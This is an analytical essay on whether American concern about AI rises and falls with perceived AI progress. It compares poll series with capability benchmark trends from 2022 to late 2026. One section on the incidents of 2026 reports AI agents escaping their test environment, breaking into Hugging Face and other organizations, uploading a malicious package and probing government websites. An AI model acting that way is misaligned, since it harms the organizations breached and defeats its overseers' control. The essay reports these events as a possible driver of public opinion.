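# Does concern about AI risk rise and fall with perceived AI progress?

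## What it means for concern to track progress

Pollsters have regularly asked the public about artificial intelligence (AI) since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the same period, AI companies have released a series of increasingly capable systems. Worry about AI might plausibly grow when the technology seems to advance quickly and shrink when it seems to slow. If so, public support for regulating AI would depend partly on when companies release new systems, and it could weaken in a year with few major releases.

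One American series at first fits the idea that concern tracks progress, but later does not. Pew Research Center (2026) asks a standing panel of American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, 38% were more concerned than excited. The share had risen to 52% by early August 2023, and in June 2026, after three more years of large advances, it was again 52%.

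### Four kinds of concern

"Concern" can mean at least four things here, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

General unease is the view that AI is worrying, or does more harm than good overall, without reference to a particular harm. The question above measures it, as does a May 2026 poll by the polling company YouGov (2026), which found that 51% of Americans were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 25% were optimistic. A pessimistic answer could reflect worry about faked videos, a child's homework or the end of the world, and the figure doesn't distinguish between them.

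Extinction worry is stated concern that AI could end or destroy humanity. It is much rarer, at least in its strong form. Three weeks after the May poll, YouGov (2026) put to respondents a claim adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. Some 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. In the same poll 65% said that AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 43% of the sample thought AI was moving too fast without accepting Yudkowsky's claim. (His sentence asserts certain death. A question about whether extinction is possible would presumably draw in more people.)

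Salience is how important people consider AI compared with other issues. Someone can be sure that AI will do harm and still vote based on food prices. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, distinguish what people think about AI from how they feel about it and how they act. The great majority of the roughly 1,800 survey questions on AI in their database ask only about what people think. Such polls are weak evidence of whether worried people will act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization, as one would expect if people can worry about extinction without treating it as a priority.

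Another measure of concern is action by elites, meaning here lawmakers, officials, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies. Hearings, bills and signed statements are easy to count, but they may lag behind public concern. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) examined Anthony Downs's theory that the public becomes alarmed about a problem, learns what solving it would require, and gradually loses interest. It found that organizational activity on an issue peaked during the peak of public concern or immediately after it. Congress could therefore be most active on AI after concern in the polls has begun to fall. Elite action is also awkward to use as a measure because it may influence public concern as well as reflect it, as when a senator responds to public worry in a speech that voters hear.

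### Measured and perceived progress

Actual progress is improvement in what AI systems can do. A reasonable measure of it is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Perceived progress is how fast people believe AI is advancing, and only perceived progress can move opinion directly. Someone who uses a model to plan dinners may notice no difference when its score on research mathematics doubles, and a disappointing launch may persuade the same person that AI has stalled even as the ECI keeps rising.

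Perceived progress is hard to measure. Pollsters often ask whether AI is moving too fast, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of Americans said so in February 2026. But "too fast" is partly a complaint. Someone who thinks AI is improving slowly but doing damage could give that answer, so using it to explain concern is nearly circular. Questions about AI's ability measure perceived progress more directly. YouGov's late-May poll found that 43% of Americans thought AI reasoned worse than humans, 21% about the same and 17% better. Adults under 45 rated AI's reasoning more highly than older adults did, but they were also more likely to expect AI to improve their own lives. Being impressed by AI is evidently different from being alarmed by it, at least when comparing people at a single moment.

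### Five explanations and what would count against them

Concern jumped in 2023 and then stayed flat, and there are several possible explanations. More than one could be true, but each, taken alone, leads to a prediction that the record could contradict.

If concern follows perceived progress, it should rise after a jump and fall during a lull. A jump is a release or event that people widely see as a large advance, and a lull is a period when many commentators say progress has slowed, whether or not it has. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which reports a repeated national survey, found that Americans saw more threat from AI in 2023 than in 2021 and expected sentient AI to arrive increasingly soon. This is weak support, because two things that rise together over two years may have a common cause. It would be strong evidence against this account if the public noticed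 a lull and concern did not fall, or noticed a jump and concern did not rise. Concern has been flat since 2023, which is already evidence against the account unless perceived progress was also flat.

Concern may instead follow cues, which are public statements by trusted or prominent people whose opinions others adopt. The model is public concern about climate change. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarizes research for reporters, notes that the share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007 and fell to 28% in 2010, while scientific opinion stayed nearly unanimous. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of concern and tested whether it changed with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, elite cues, advocacy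 and the economy. Elite cues and the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage also mattered, but the coverage itself largely followed those two. The Journalist's Resource reports that the strongest single influences were statements by Democrats in Congress, which raised concern, and Republican roll-call votes, which lowered it.

If concern about AI works the same way, it should change after prominent warnings or reassurances, whether or not a new model has been released, and the two parties' supporters should diverge when their leaders do. A burst of warnings that didn't change the polls would count against this account, as would a rise in concern that no warning preceded.

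A third account holds that concern is driven mainly by incidents, meaning real events in which an AI system did harm or acted without authorization. If so, concern should rise abruptly after a well-publicized incident, even during a lull in progress, and should not change after product launches. *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, an online essay, argues that opinion could shift suddenly if AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) caused major damage, or if many people lost their jobs. Climate research on this question is mixed. Brulle and colleagues found no effect of extreme weather on aggregate opinion, but Carmichael and Brulle did find one in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, which covers 2001 to 2013 and uses a different statistical method. Unchanged polls after an incident that most people had heard of would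 be strong evidence against this account.

Jobs and personal experience are a fourth possible explanation. In its early-May poll, YouGov found that 74% of people who were very worried about AI replacing jobs their family depends on were pessimistic about AI in general, against 35% of people who were not worried about jobs at all. If this explanation is right, unease should rise with expected or actual layoffs, and a rise in job fears without a rise in unease would count against it. The overall figures seem to show such a rise, though the results by age group give a different impression. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, while general unease went from 51% to 52%.

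| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 to 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% to 73% (+12) | 39% to 55% (+16) |
| 30–49 | 66% to 74% (+8) | 47% to 51% (+4) |
| 65 and over | 58% to 63% (+5) | 59% to 59% (0) |
| 50–64 | 69% to 72% (+3) | 56% to 47% (−9) |

Among these groups, larger increases in job fears always came with larger increases in unease. But four groups are very few, their margins of error are wider than the full sample's, and the table cannot show which change caused the other. Still, the group results support the jobs account more than the national totals do.

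The personal-experience half of that account is harder to test. Gottfried and colleagues reported chatbot use at 33% of adults in 2024 and 49% in 2026, though the question changed in between. Unease barely moved. Using a chatbot might reassure people or alarm them, so anyone who explains concern by experience has to say beforehand which effect they expect. Otherwise, no result could count against the explanation.

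The remaining possibility is a ratchet, in which people learned in 2023 that AI was powerful and might affect them, formed an opinion, and kept it. Later jumps in progress would then add little concern, and lulls would not reduce it. A clear fall lasting several polls would refute this account, and so would a second rise as large as the first. A ratchet is easy to confuse with saturation, where a survey measure has little room left to rise, because both produce a flat line while AI keeps advancing. A lull would help distinguish them, since concern could fall under saturation but not under a ratchet. The age figures are already evidence against the simplest version of the ratchet. Between 2023 and 2026, unease rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64, so the national figure is stable partly because these changes offset each other.

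Lulls in progress are generally a more useful test than jumps. A jump tends to bring warnings and talk of layoffs, so nearly every account predicts that concern will rise. When progress seems to slow, the perceived-progress account predicts a fall in concern and the ratchet predicts none, while the predictions of the other three depend on whether warnings, incidents and layoffs continue.

### How large a change two polls can show

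Because a poll questions a sample, two readings will differ by luck even when opinion has not moved. If one poll finds a share p₁ among n₁ people and a separate poll finds p₂ among n₂, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

Each term is the squared standard error of one poll. The two add up, so a change between polls is less certain than either poll's result. If opinion has not changed, about 95% of differences will be smaller than 1.96 standard errors of the difference.

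Weighting widens the margin of error. If young men make up a tenth of the population but only a twentieth of the respondents, the pollster counts each of them twice. If those few happen to be unusually cheerful about AI, their cheerfulness also counts twice. Weighting makes the poll less biased, but its results vary more, as if it had interviewed fewer people. Statisticians call the factor by which the variance increases the design effect, and estimate it as 1 + L, where L is the squared ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean. If half the respondents have a weight of 0.5 and half a weight of 1.5, the design effect is 1.25. Dividing each n in the formula by the design effect corrects for this. Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, gives the example of 1,000 interviews with a design effect of 1.5, which are as precise as 667 unweighted interviews, so the margin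 of error grows from 3.1 points to 3.8.

Pew Research Center reports a margin of error of 1.8 points, including the effect of weighting, for its June 2026 wave of 3,488 people. Two separate samples with that margin must differ by about 2.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Waves of one panel may share members, which would lower this threshold somewhat. The fourteen-point rise is much larger than the threshold. The readings since then (52%, 51%, 50% and 52%) differ by at most two points, and a true two-point fall during a lull would have been indistinguishable from noise. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* recommends looking at a run of polls, since a gradual movement across several can be good evidence even when no single step is.

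The formula also assumes random selection. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a probability panel. The centre posts invitations to addresses chosen at random from a Postal Service file, so people cannot volunteer. Many of those invited never join or later drop out, and the response rate over all stages is 3%, so the results depend heavily on weighting. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, made up of people who signed up to take surveys, and picks respondents from it to resemble the population. Langer Research holds that a margin of sampling error requires a probability sample, and the margin on an opt-in poll does assume that selection and weighting have removed whatever makes volunteers different. A biased sample matters less for tracking change, because a constant bias cancels out when one reading is subtracted from another. It still matters if the bias shifts, for instance if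 online volunteers took up chatbots sooner than everyone else.

Question wording can distort a comparison between polls more than sampling error does. On 9–11 May 2026 YouGov interviewed 1,549 adult citizens, of whom 71% said AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later it interviewed 1,604, and 65% said AI was advancing too quickly. The formula gives a standard error of 1.7 points, so a gap of more than 3.2 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Both polls have reported margins of error of 3.5 points, compared with about 2.5 for simple random samples, which implies a design effect near 2 and raises the threshold to about 4.6 points. The six-point fall exceeds even the higher threshold. But the May question offered only three answers (too fast, the right pace and too slowly), which together account for all respondents. In the later poll the same three account for 88%. Among people who chose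 one of them, 74% said "too quickly", slightly more than in May. An analyst looking for a lull effect could therefore have found a statistically significant one that was produced by the answer options.

Pollsters also haven't asked often enough. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) calls long-run, comparable opinion data on AI rare. The series that opened this section has six readings since 2021, the first with a different wording, while the climate researchers had 74 surveys. The whole rise also falls between two consecutive readings. In those months OpenAI released GPT-4, well-known researchers and executives signed public warnings about AI, and millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time. Two readings can't show how much each of these events contributed to the fourteen-point rise.

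## When AI seemed to leap ahead and when it seemed to slow

The table gives the main dates when AI seemed to be advancing quickly or stalling, from the release of ChatGPT to the start of December 2026. These dates are needed to test whether concern follows perceived progress. The labels reflect how people who follow AI closely saw each event at the time. Some of those views were wrong, and much of the public may never have heard of several of the events.

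| Date | Event | Kind | Who saw it that way at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Jump | Journalists and millions of new users |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Jump | AI researchers and executives, some of whom called for a pause |
| November 2024 | News reports of a scaling "wall" | Lull | Technology reporters and some researchers, though OpenAI's chief executive disagreed |
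| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1 | Jump | Investors and much of the press |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | Lull | Disappointed users and critics of the industry |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | Jump | AI evaluators |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Incident | The companies involved and the press |
| September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Jump | OpenAI, though some critics disputed the larger claims |
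| 5 November 2026 | A report that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic | Jump | AI forecasters and safety researchers |
| 20 November 2026 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude | Jump | Mathematicians and safety researchers |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic announces a delay to its next model | None of these | Anthropic, which called the delay a safety measure |

### The "wall" and the disappointment with GPT-5

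In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading AI companies were getting smaller gains than they had hoped for from training bigger models on more data with more computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied that progress had hit a wall. Talk of a slowdown faded in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and DeepSeek claimed to have trained it cheaply. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost about a sixth of its market value in a day.

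AI progress seemed to slow again after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people had expected an advance as large as GPT-4 had been. Users complained that the new model was curt and made simple mistakes, and they objected when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, an older model they preferred. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, called GPT-5 overhyped, and Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI would ever get much better.

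Some of this disappointment was about tone and had little to do with ability. The rest depended on what people compared GPT-5 with. It scored about 150 on the ECI, 24 points above GPT-4, but OpenAI had released several models in between, including o3, which Epoch AI scores at 147. The improvement would have seemed small to someone who had been using o3 since April and very large to someone who had last tried a chatbot in 2023.

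### Actual progress at the same dates

The ECI gives a different history from the commentary. These are the highest scores at the start and end of each period, with the rate of increase between them.

| Period | Highest ECI score | Points a year | How AI seemed to be doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to May 2024 | 125.8 to 128.8 | 2.6 | Leaping ahead after GPT-4 |
| May to December 2024 | 128.8 to 142.7 | 23 | Hitting a wall, from November |
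| December 2024 to August 2025 | 142.7 to 150 | 12 | Surging with R1, then disappointing |
| August to November 2025 | 150 to 154 | 14 | Slowing after GPT-5 |
| November 2025 to September 2026 | 154 to 167 | 16 | Leaping ahead |

AI seemed to be moving fastest in the 14 months after GPT-4, but progress was slowest then, with the best score rising by only three points. Most of the fourteen-point rise in general unease came in the same period or just before it. The public was probably catching up. GPT-4 was a large advance when it came out, but people needed months to try it, read about it and come across it at work. AI can therefore seem to be advancing quickly when actual progress is slow.

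Epoch AI's own estimate, published in its newsletter, is higher than 2.6 points a year, at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. This is because its trend line starts in December 2021 and so includes the arrival of GPT-4. Epoch AI also warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. By either estimate, progress sped up in 2024.

The reports of a wall came in the middle of this acceleration. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and its o1 scored 142.7 in December, and the 90% confidence intervals of the two scores don't overlap. Epoch AI also finds that the time horizon, another measure of progress, began to grow 40% faster in October 2024, a month before the reports appeared. (The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model can complete half the time. METR, a research organization that evaluates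 AI systems, produces it.)

The reporters were partly right. They were mostly writing about the older method of making models bigger, which did give slower progress. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024, models without reasoning have gained only 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the best models overall. But companies had found another method, so readers who took "scaling has hit a wall" to mean "AI has hit a wall" were misled.

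People who felt AI slow down in the summer of 2025 had slightly better grounds. The best score rose three points between o3 in April and GPT-5 in August, compared with about four expected from the trend. But that shortfall is well within the uncertainty of the scores, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November. R1 was the opposite case, an apparent leap that did not improve on the best available AI. It changed beliefs about who could build such systems and at what cost, but Epoch AI's sequence of record-setting reasoning models goes straight from o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

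Rates over a few months depend heavily on the choice of endpoints, so the figure of 23 points a year in 2024 is only a rough estimate, but longer comparisons give the same overall result. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, and none of this work points to a slowdown after the spring of 2024. In both lulls, then, commentators perceived a slowdown that the main measures do not show. If concern had fallen at those dates, the explanation would be perception rather than actual progress.

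### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. In one of these cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers download Python software (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites.

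These events are hard to separate from jumps in capability. An AI system that breaks into a company without authorization also shows that it is capable of doing so. Someone who became more worried after reading about the Hugging Face incident might have been reacting to the harm or to the skill. The incidents also fell between Mythos Preview in April and GPT-6 Astra in September. METR could say only that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, because its test tasks were too short to measure anything longer. The incidents and perceived progress would therefore explain a rise in concern during the summer of 2026 about equally well.

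### November 2026

One of the events that alarmed specialists in November 2026 concerned progress that outsiders could not have seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI's help with the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

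The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It also relies on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Even if the estimate is right, the public could hardly have noticed the acceleration, because it shows up mainly in models Anthropic had not released. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Until 2025, people could in principle judge AI's progress by using it. If the most capable systems now stay inside the companies for months,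 perceived progress depends much more on what insiders choose to disclose.

A far more visible event followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the problem, told reporters that it was "a monumental moment in human history", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, though he had not yet seen a manuscript. Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations behind Lean and its main library certified all 17 million lines the day after the announcement.

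Specialists agreed that this was a jump but drew different conclusions from it. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), called it the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. He added that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thought people would remember it as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University, was more relaxed. He thought the exchange between Alpöge and Claude showed AI working "more like a tool" and helped dispel the idea of a "machine god".

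Sceptics spoke up in the same month. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, wrote that a long-running Stanford study of AI had found that scaling was reaching its limits. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. METR's own updated tests partly supported his argument. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential progress on tasks that a computer can check and much weaker results on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found the latest release, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many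 ways.

This does not amount to a lull, because Naam mostly complains that people overestimate what AI can do at work, and few others were saying in November that progress had slowed. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that the proof and the METR report had frightened many people in the industry.

Anthropic's delay is a different sort of slowdown. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models. If other companies did the same, the public would eventually see fewer releases, much as in a lull, but would also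 hear executives explain that they had slowed down because AI was dangerous. If concern stayed high in those conditions, we would learn little about how people react when AI simply stops improving.

### What "too fast" measures

Three pollsters asked Americans in 2026 whether AI was moving too fast. In a January Fox News poll, 59% said it was moving too quickly, 33% said the pace was right and 6% said too slowly, according to *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026). In an early-May YouGov poll for *The Economist*, the figures were 71%, 27% and 2%. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too quickly and 8% too slowly.

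The three readings more likely differ because of how the polls were conducted than because alarm rose after Mythos Preview and eased by September. Easing would be a strange response to a summer of break-ins followed by GPT-6 Astra. AP-NORC recruits its panel at random, unlike YouGov, and YouGov's own two May polls differed by six points because they offered different answer options.

Even a consistent series would be hard to interpret, because "too fast" means faster than the respondent wants. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, said that AI "progresses fast on its own" but that "the speed doesn't really bother me". She perceives rapid progress but presumably wouldn't call it too fast. An incident could raise the share who answer "too fast" by making people want slower development, even if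 nobody thought AI had sped up. And someone who wants no further development will answer "too fast" as long as there is any progress, so a lull wouldn't change that answer.

The results by party suggest that people's answers depend a good deal on what they want. In September 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too quickly", a gap of 22 points, although supporters of both parties live with the same technology. In YouGov's May poll the gap was nine points. Some of the change may be due to the polls coming from different pollsters. But President Trump spent part of September arguing against any slowdown, and it seems more plausible that Republicans had become more willing to accept fast progress than that they had stopped noticing it.

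### Surveys closer to perceived progress

For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults in March 2026 whether AI was developing faster than they had expected, about as fast, or not as fast. Of these, 51% said faster, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. This question is a better measure of perceived progress because it does not ask whether people approve. The party gap was also much smaller, with 58% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans choosing "faster". In the same survey, 49% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, so perceived speed can explain little of that difference.

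The question is of limited use for tracking progress because its answers depend on people's expectations, which change. After a few years of rapid progress, people may come to expect it, and the share saying "faster" would then fall even if AI had not slowed. A rise in the share saying "not as fast" would be a better sign of a lull. That share was 8% in March, seven months after the disappointment with GPT-5, so either few people had ever been disappointed or later releases had changed the minds of those who were. Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, the only one that could have provided a comparison from before GPT-5, did not include the question.

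Some polls ask how good AI is rather than how fast it is improving. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares answers from 2023 and 2026 on whether AI does certain tasks better than people, worse, or about the same. The share saying "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of that shift was to "about the same". The share saying "better" rose from 26% to 29% for helping students with homework, and opinions about AI's hiring recommendations hardly changed. Americans still rated AI below people overall on every task.

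These changes are small for three years in which the best ECI score rose by at least 28 points. Shifts this small would also make a lull hard to detect with this measure. The largest, on driving, averages a little over two percentage points a year. If AI had stopped improving for a whole year and everyone had noticed, the result would have differed by about two points, which is below the 2.5-point threshold for detecting a difference between two samples of the size Pew uses.

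Americans do not seem to expect AI to improve much over the next ten years. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to compare AI with professionals at 22 tasks, both now and a decade from now, with each person rating a random 15 of them. For scientific research, 26% thought AI was already better than professionals and 28% thought it would be in ten years. For translation, the share fell from 47% to 45%. Averaged over all 22 tasks, the share rating AI better than professionals was only four points higher for the future than for the present. Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. Given their low expectations, that view makes more sense as an objection to how quickly AI is entering their lives than as a belief that its abilities are improving rapidly.

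None of these surveys shows that the general public noticed the lulls of November 2024 and August 2025. The questions about pace were all asked in 2026, and Gallup's two readings on capability came one before both lulls and one after. Our World in Data tracks a YouGov question, updated twice a year, on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Its waves are close enough together to fall on either side of a lull, but the word "ever" makes the question poor at detecting one. Someone could decide in August 2025 that AI had stalled for several years and still expect robots to surpass human intelligence eventually.

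Given the gap in the evidence, if polls show that worry stayed level through both lulls, the reason may simply be that most people never heard that progress had supposedly slowed.

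## Surveys of general unease about AI

Five pollsters have measured Americans' general unease about AI more than once since 2021, each using a different question. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has the longest series, although the 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks and the later ones did not. Bentley-Gallup (2023), an annual survey by Gallup and Bentley University, first covered AI in May 2023, so it has no data from before ChatGPT. The newest series, in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes only two surveys, but the centre interviewed largely the same people both times.

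| Pollster and answer counted | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | People interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 37% (Nov 2021), 38% (Dec 2022) | 52% (Jul–Aug) | 51% (Aug) | 50% (Jun) | 52% (Jun) | 3,488 in 2026 |
| Gallup, with Bentley University: AI does more harm than good | | 40% (May) | 31% (Apr–May) | 31% (May) | 39% | 5,458 in 2023, 5,835 in 2024, 3,007 in 2025 |
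| Quinnipiac University: AI will do more harm than good in your day-to-day life | | | | 44% (Apr) | 55% (Mar), 53% (Sep) | 1,562 in 2025, 1,397 in March 2026 |
| YouGov: the effects of AI on society will be negative | | | 34% (Dec) | 40% (Mar), 41% (Apr), 47% (Jun) | 46% (Mar–Apr) | 1,112 in June 2025, 1,099 in 2026 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: AI's impact on the U.S. over ten years will be negative | | | | | 41.9% (Feb–Mar), 39.5% (Jun–Jul) | 1,330, then 1,320 |

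Levels are not comparable between rows because the questions offer different answers. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did so in 2026. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, almost everyone chose one or the other: 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The difference between Gallup's 39% and this 57% probably comes mostly from the missing middle answer rather than from growing alarm.

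### From ChatGPT to the summer of 2023

Pew's December 2022 survey began about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, yet unease was only one point higher than a year earlier. Two weeks was too short for most people to have tried the chatbot or encountered it at work, and Pew asks about AI's growing use in daily life. The prominent warnings of 2023 had not begun either. Expectations about jobs were similarly steady. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a January 2023 survey in which 73% of Americans thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, about the same share as in April 2015.

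The December reading is therefore evidence only against an immediate reaction. People may have needed time to notice the jump, or someone prominent to tell them it was dangerous.

By the following August, unease had risen 14 points. Most of the increase came from people who had felt equally concerned and excited, whose share fell from 46% to 36%. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10%.

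The rise was also similar across ages. Pew Research Center found increases of 13 points among adults under 30, 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and 16 in each of the two older groups. If people had mainly feared for their own jobs, concern should have risen least among those over 65, most of whom have retired. If experience with chatbots had driven the rise, it should also have differed by generation, because older people use them less. Even in April 2025, Quinnipiac University found that 47% of baby boomers never used AI tools, compared with 22% of Generation Z. News about GPT-4 and the warnings that followed could have reached every age group at once, so they explain the rise better than jobs or experience.

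British unease grew too, though apparently by less. Dreksler and colleagues report that the share of Britons who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits rose five points between July 2022 and August 2023. The survey questions differed between the two countries, and that alone could explain a gap of this size. A real difference would suggest that something besides the technology mattered, since Britons had access to the same chatbots.

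### Why Gallup's measure fell

Between May 2023 and May 2024, the share of Americans telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% to 31%. The drop is too large to be due to chance, because its standard error is about 1.3 points even with a design effect of 2.

Concern fell in that period, while the best ECI score rose by only about three points. The best score then rose by about 18 points between May 2024 and the spring of 2025, but Gallup's measure stayed at 31%. One could argue that concern fell because progress had nearly stopped, but we would then expect it to have risen when progress sped up.

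In Bentley-Gallup (2024), Stephanie Marken, a senior partner at Gallup, attributes the fall in concern about AI's harmfulness to Americans' growing familiarity with the technology. The survey's results make this doubtful. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that 31% of people who considered themselves extremely knowledgeable about AI thought it did more harm than good, the same share as in the public as a whole. They were, however, more likely to see net benefits (22% against 13%). By 2026, the share of people who considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable had risen from 64% to 70%, but the share seeing net harm had gone back up to 39%.

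Attitudes to business are another possible explanation, because Gallup asks about AI in a survey about companies. Bentley-Gallup (2025) finds that 65% of Americans thought businesses had a positive effect on people's lives, up from 55% in 2022, with most of the gain before 2024. That roughly matches the timing of the change in the harm measure. Trust in how businesses use AI is more closely related to the subject, but its timing does not match. It was 21% in 2023, hardly changed in 2024, and rose to 31% in 2025, when the harm measure did not change.

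A simpler possibility is that 40% was a temporary high. Gallup interviewed people two months after GPT-4 came out, when AI researchers and executives had just called for a pause. If the alarm came partly from these warnings, it could have faded as they became less recent. Most of the fall was among people over 30. Gallup (2025) still attributed the lower figure to older Americans, and the share of under-30s who saw net harm had risen from 30% to 36%. If under-30s make up a fifth of adults, the share among older adults must have fallen from about 42% to 30%.

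If so, Pew's measure should also have fallen, but it dropped by only one point between August 2023 and August 2024. The difference in wording may explain why. Someone who decides that AI does as much good as harm is no longer in Gallup's negative group but can still feel more concerned than excited, which is what Pew measures. Unease did fall by one to three points in Pew's three older age groups that year, as expected, but those changes are too small to be sure of.

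### The two lulls

YouGov's lowest reading was 34% in December 2024, the month after the reports of a scaling wall. DeepSeek released R1 in January, and by March the figure was 40%. This sequence fits the idea that unease follows perceived progress better than any other poll result does.

This is still weak evidence. The series has no reading from before the reports that AI progress had hit a wall, so it is unclear whether 34% was a drop. Most of the later increase also needs another explanation, since the figure reached 47% at the end of June without a second event like the release of R1. Pew and Gallup, which recruit their panels at random, found no increase between 2024 and mid-2025.

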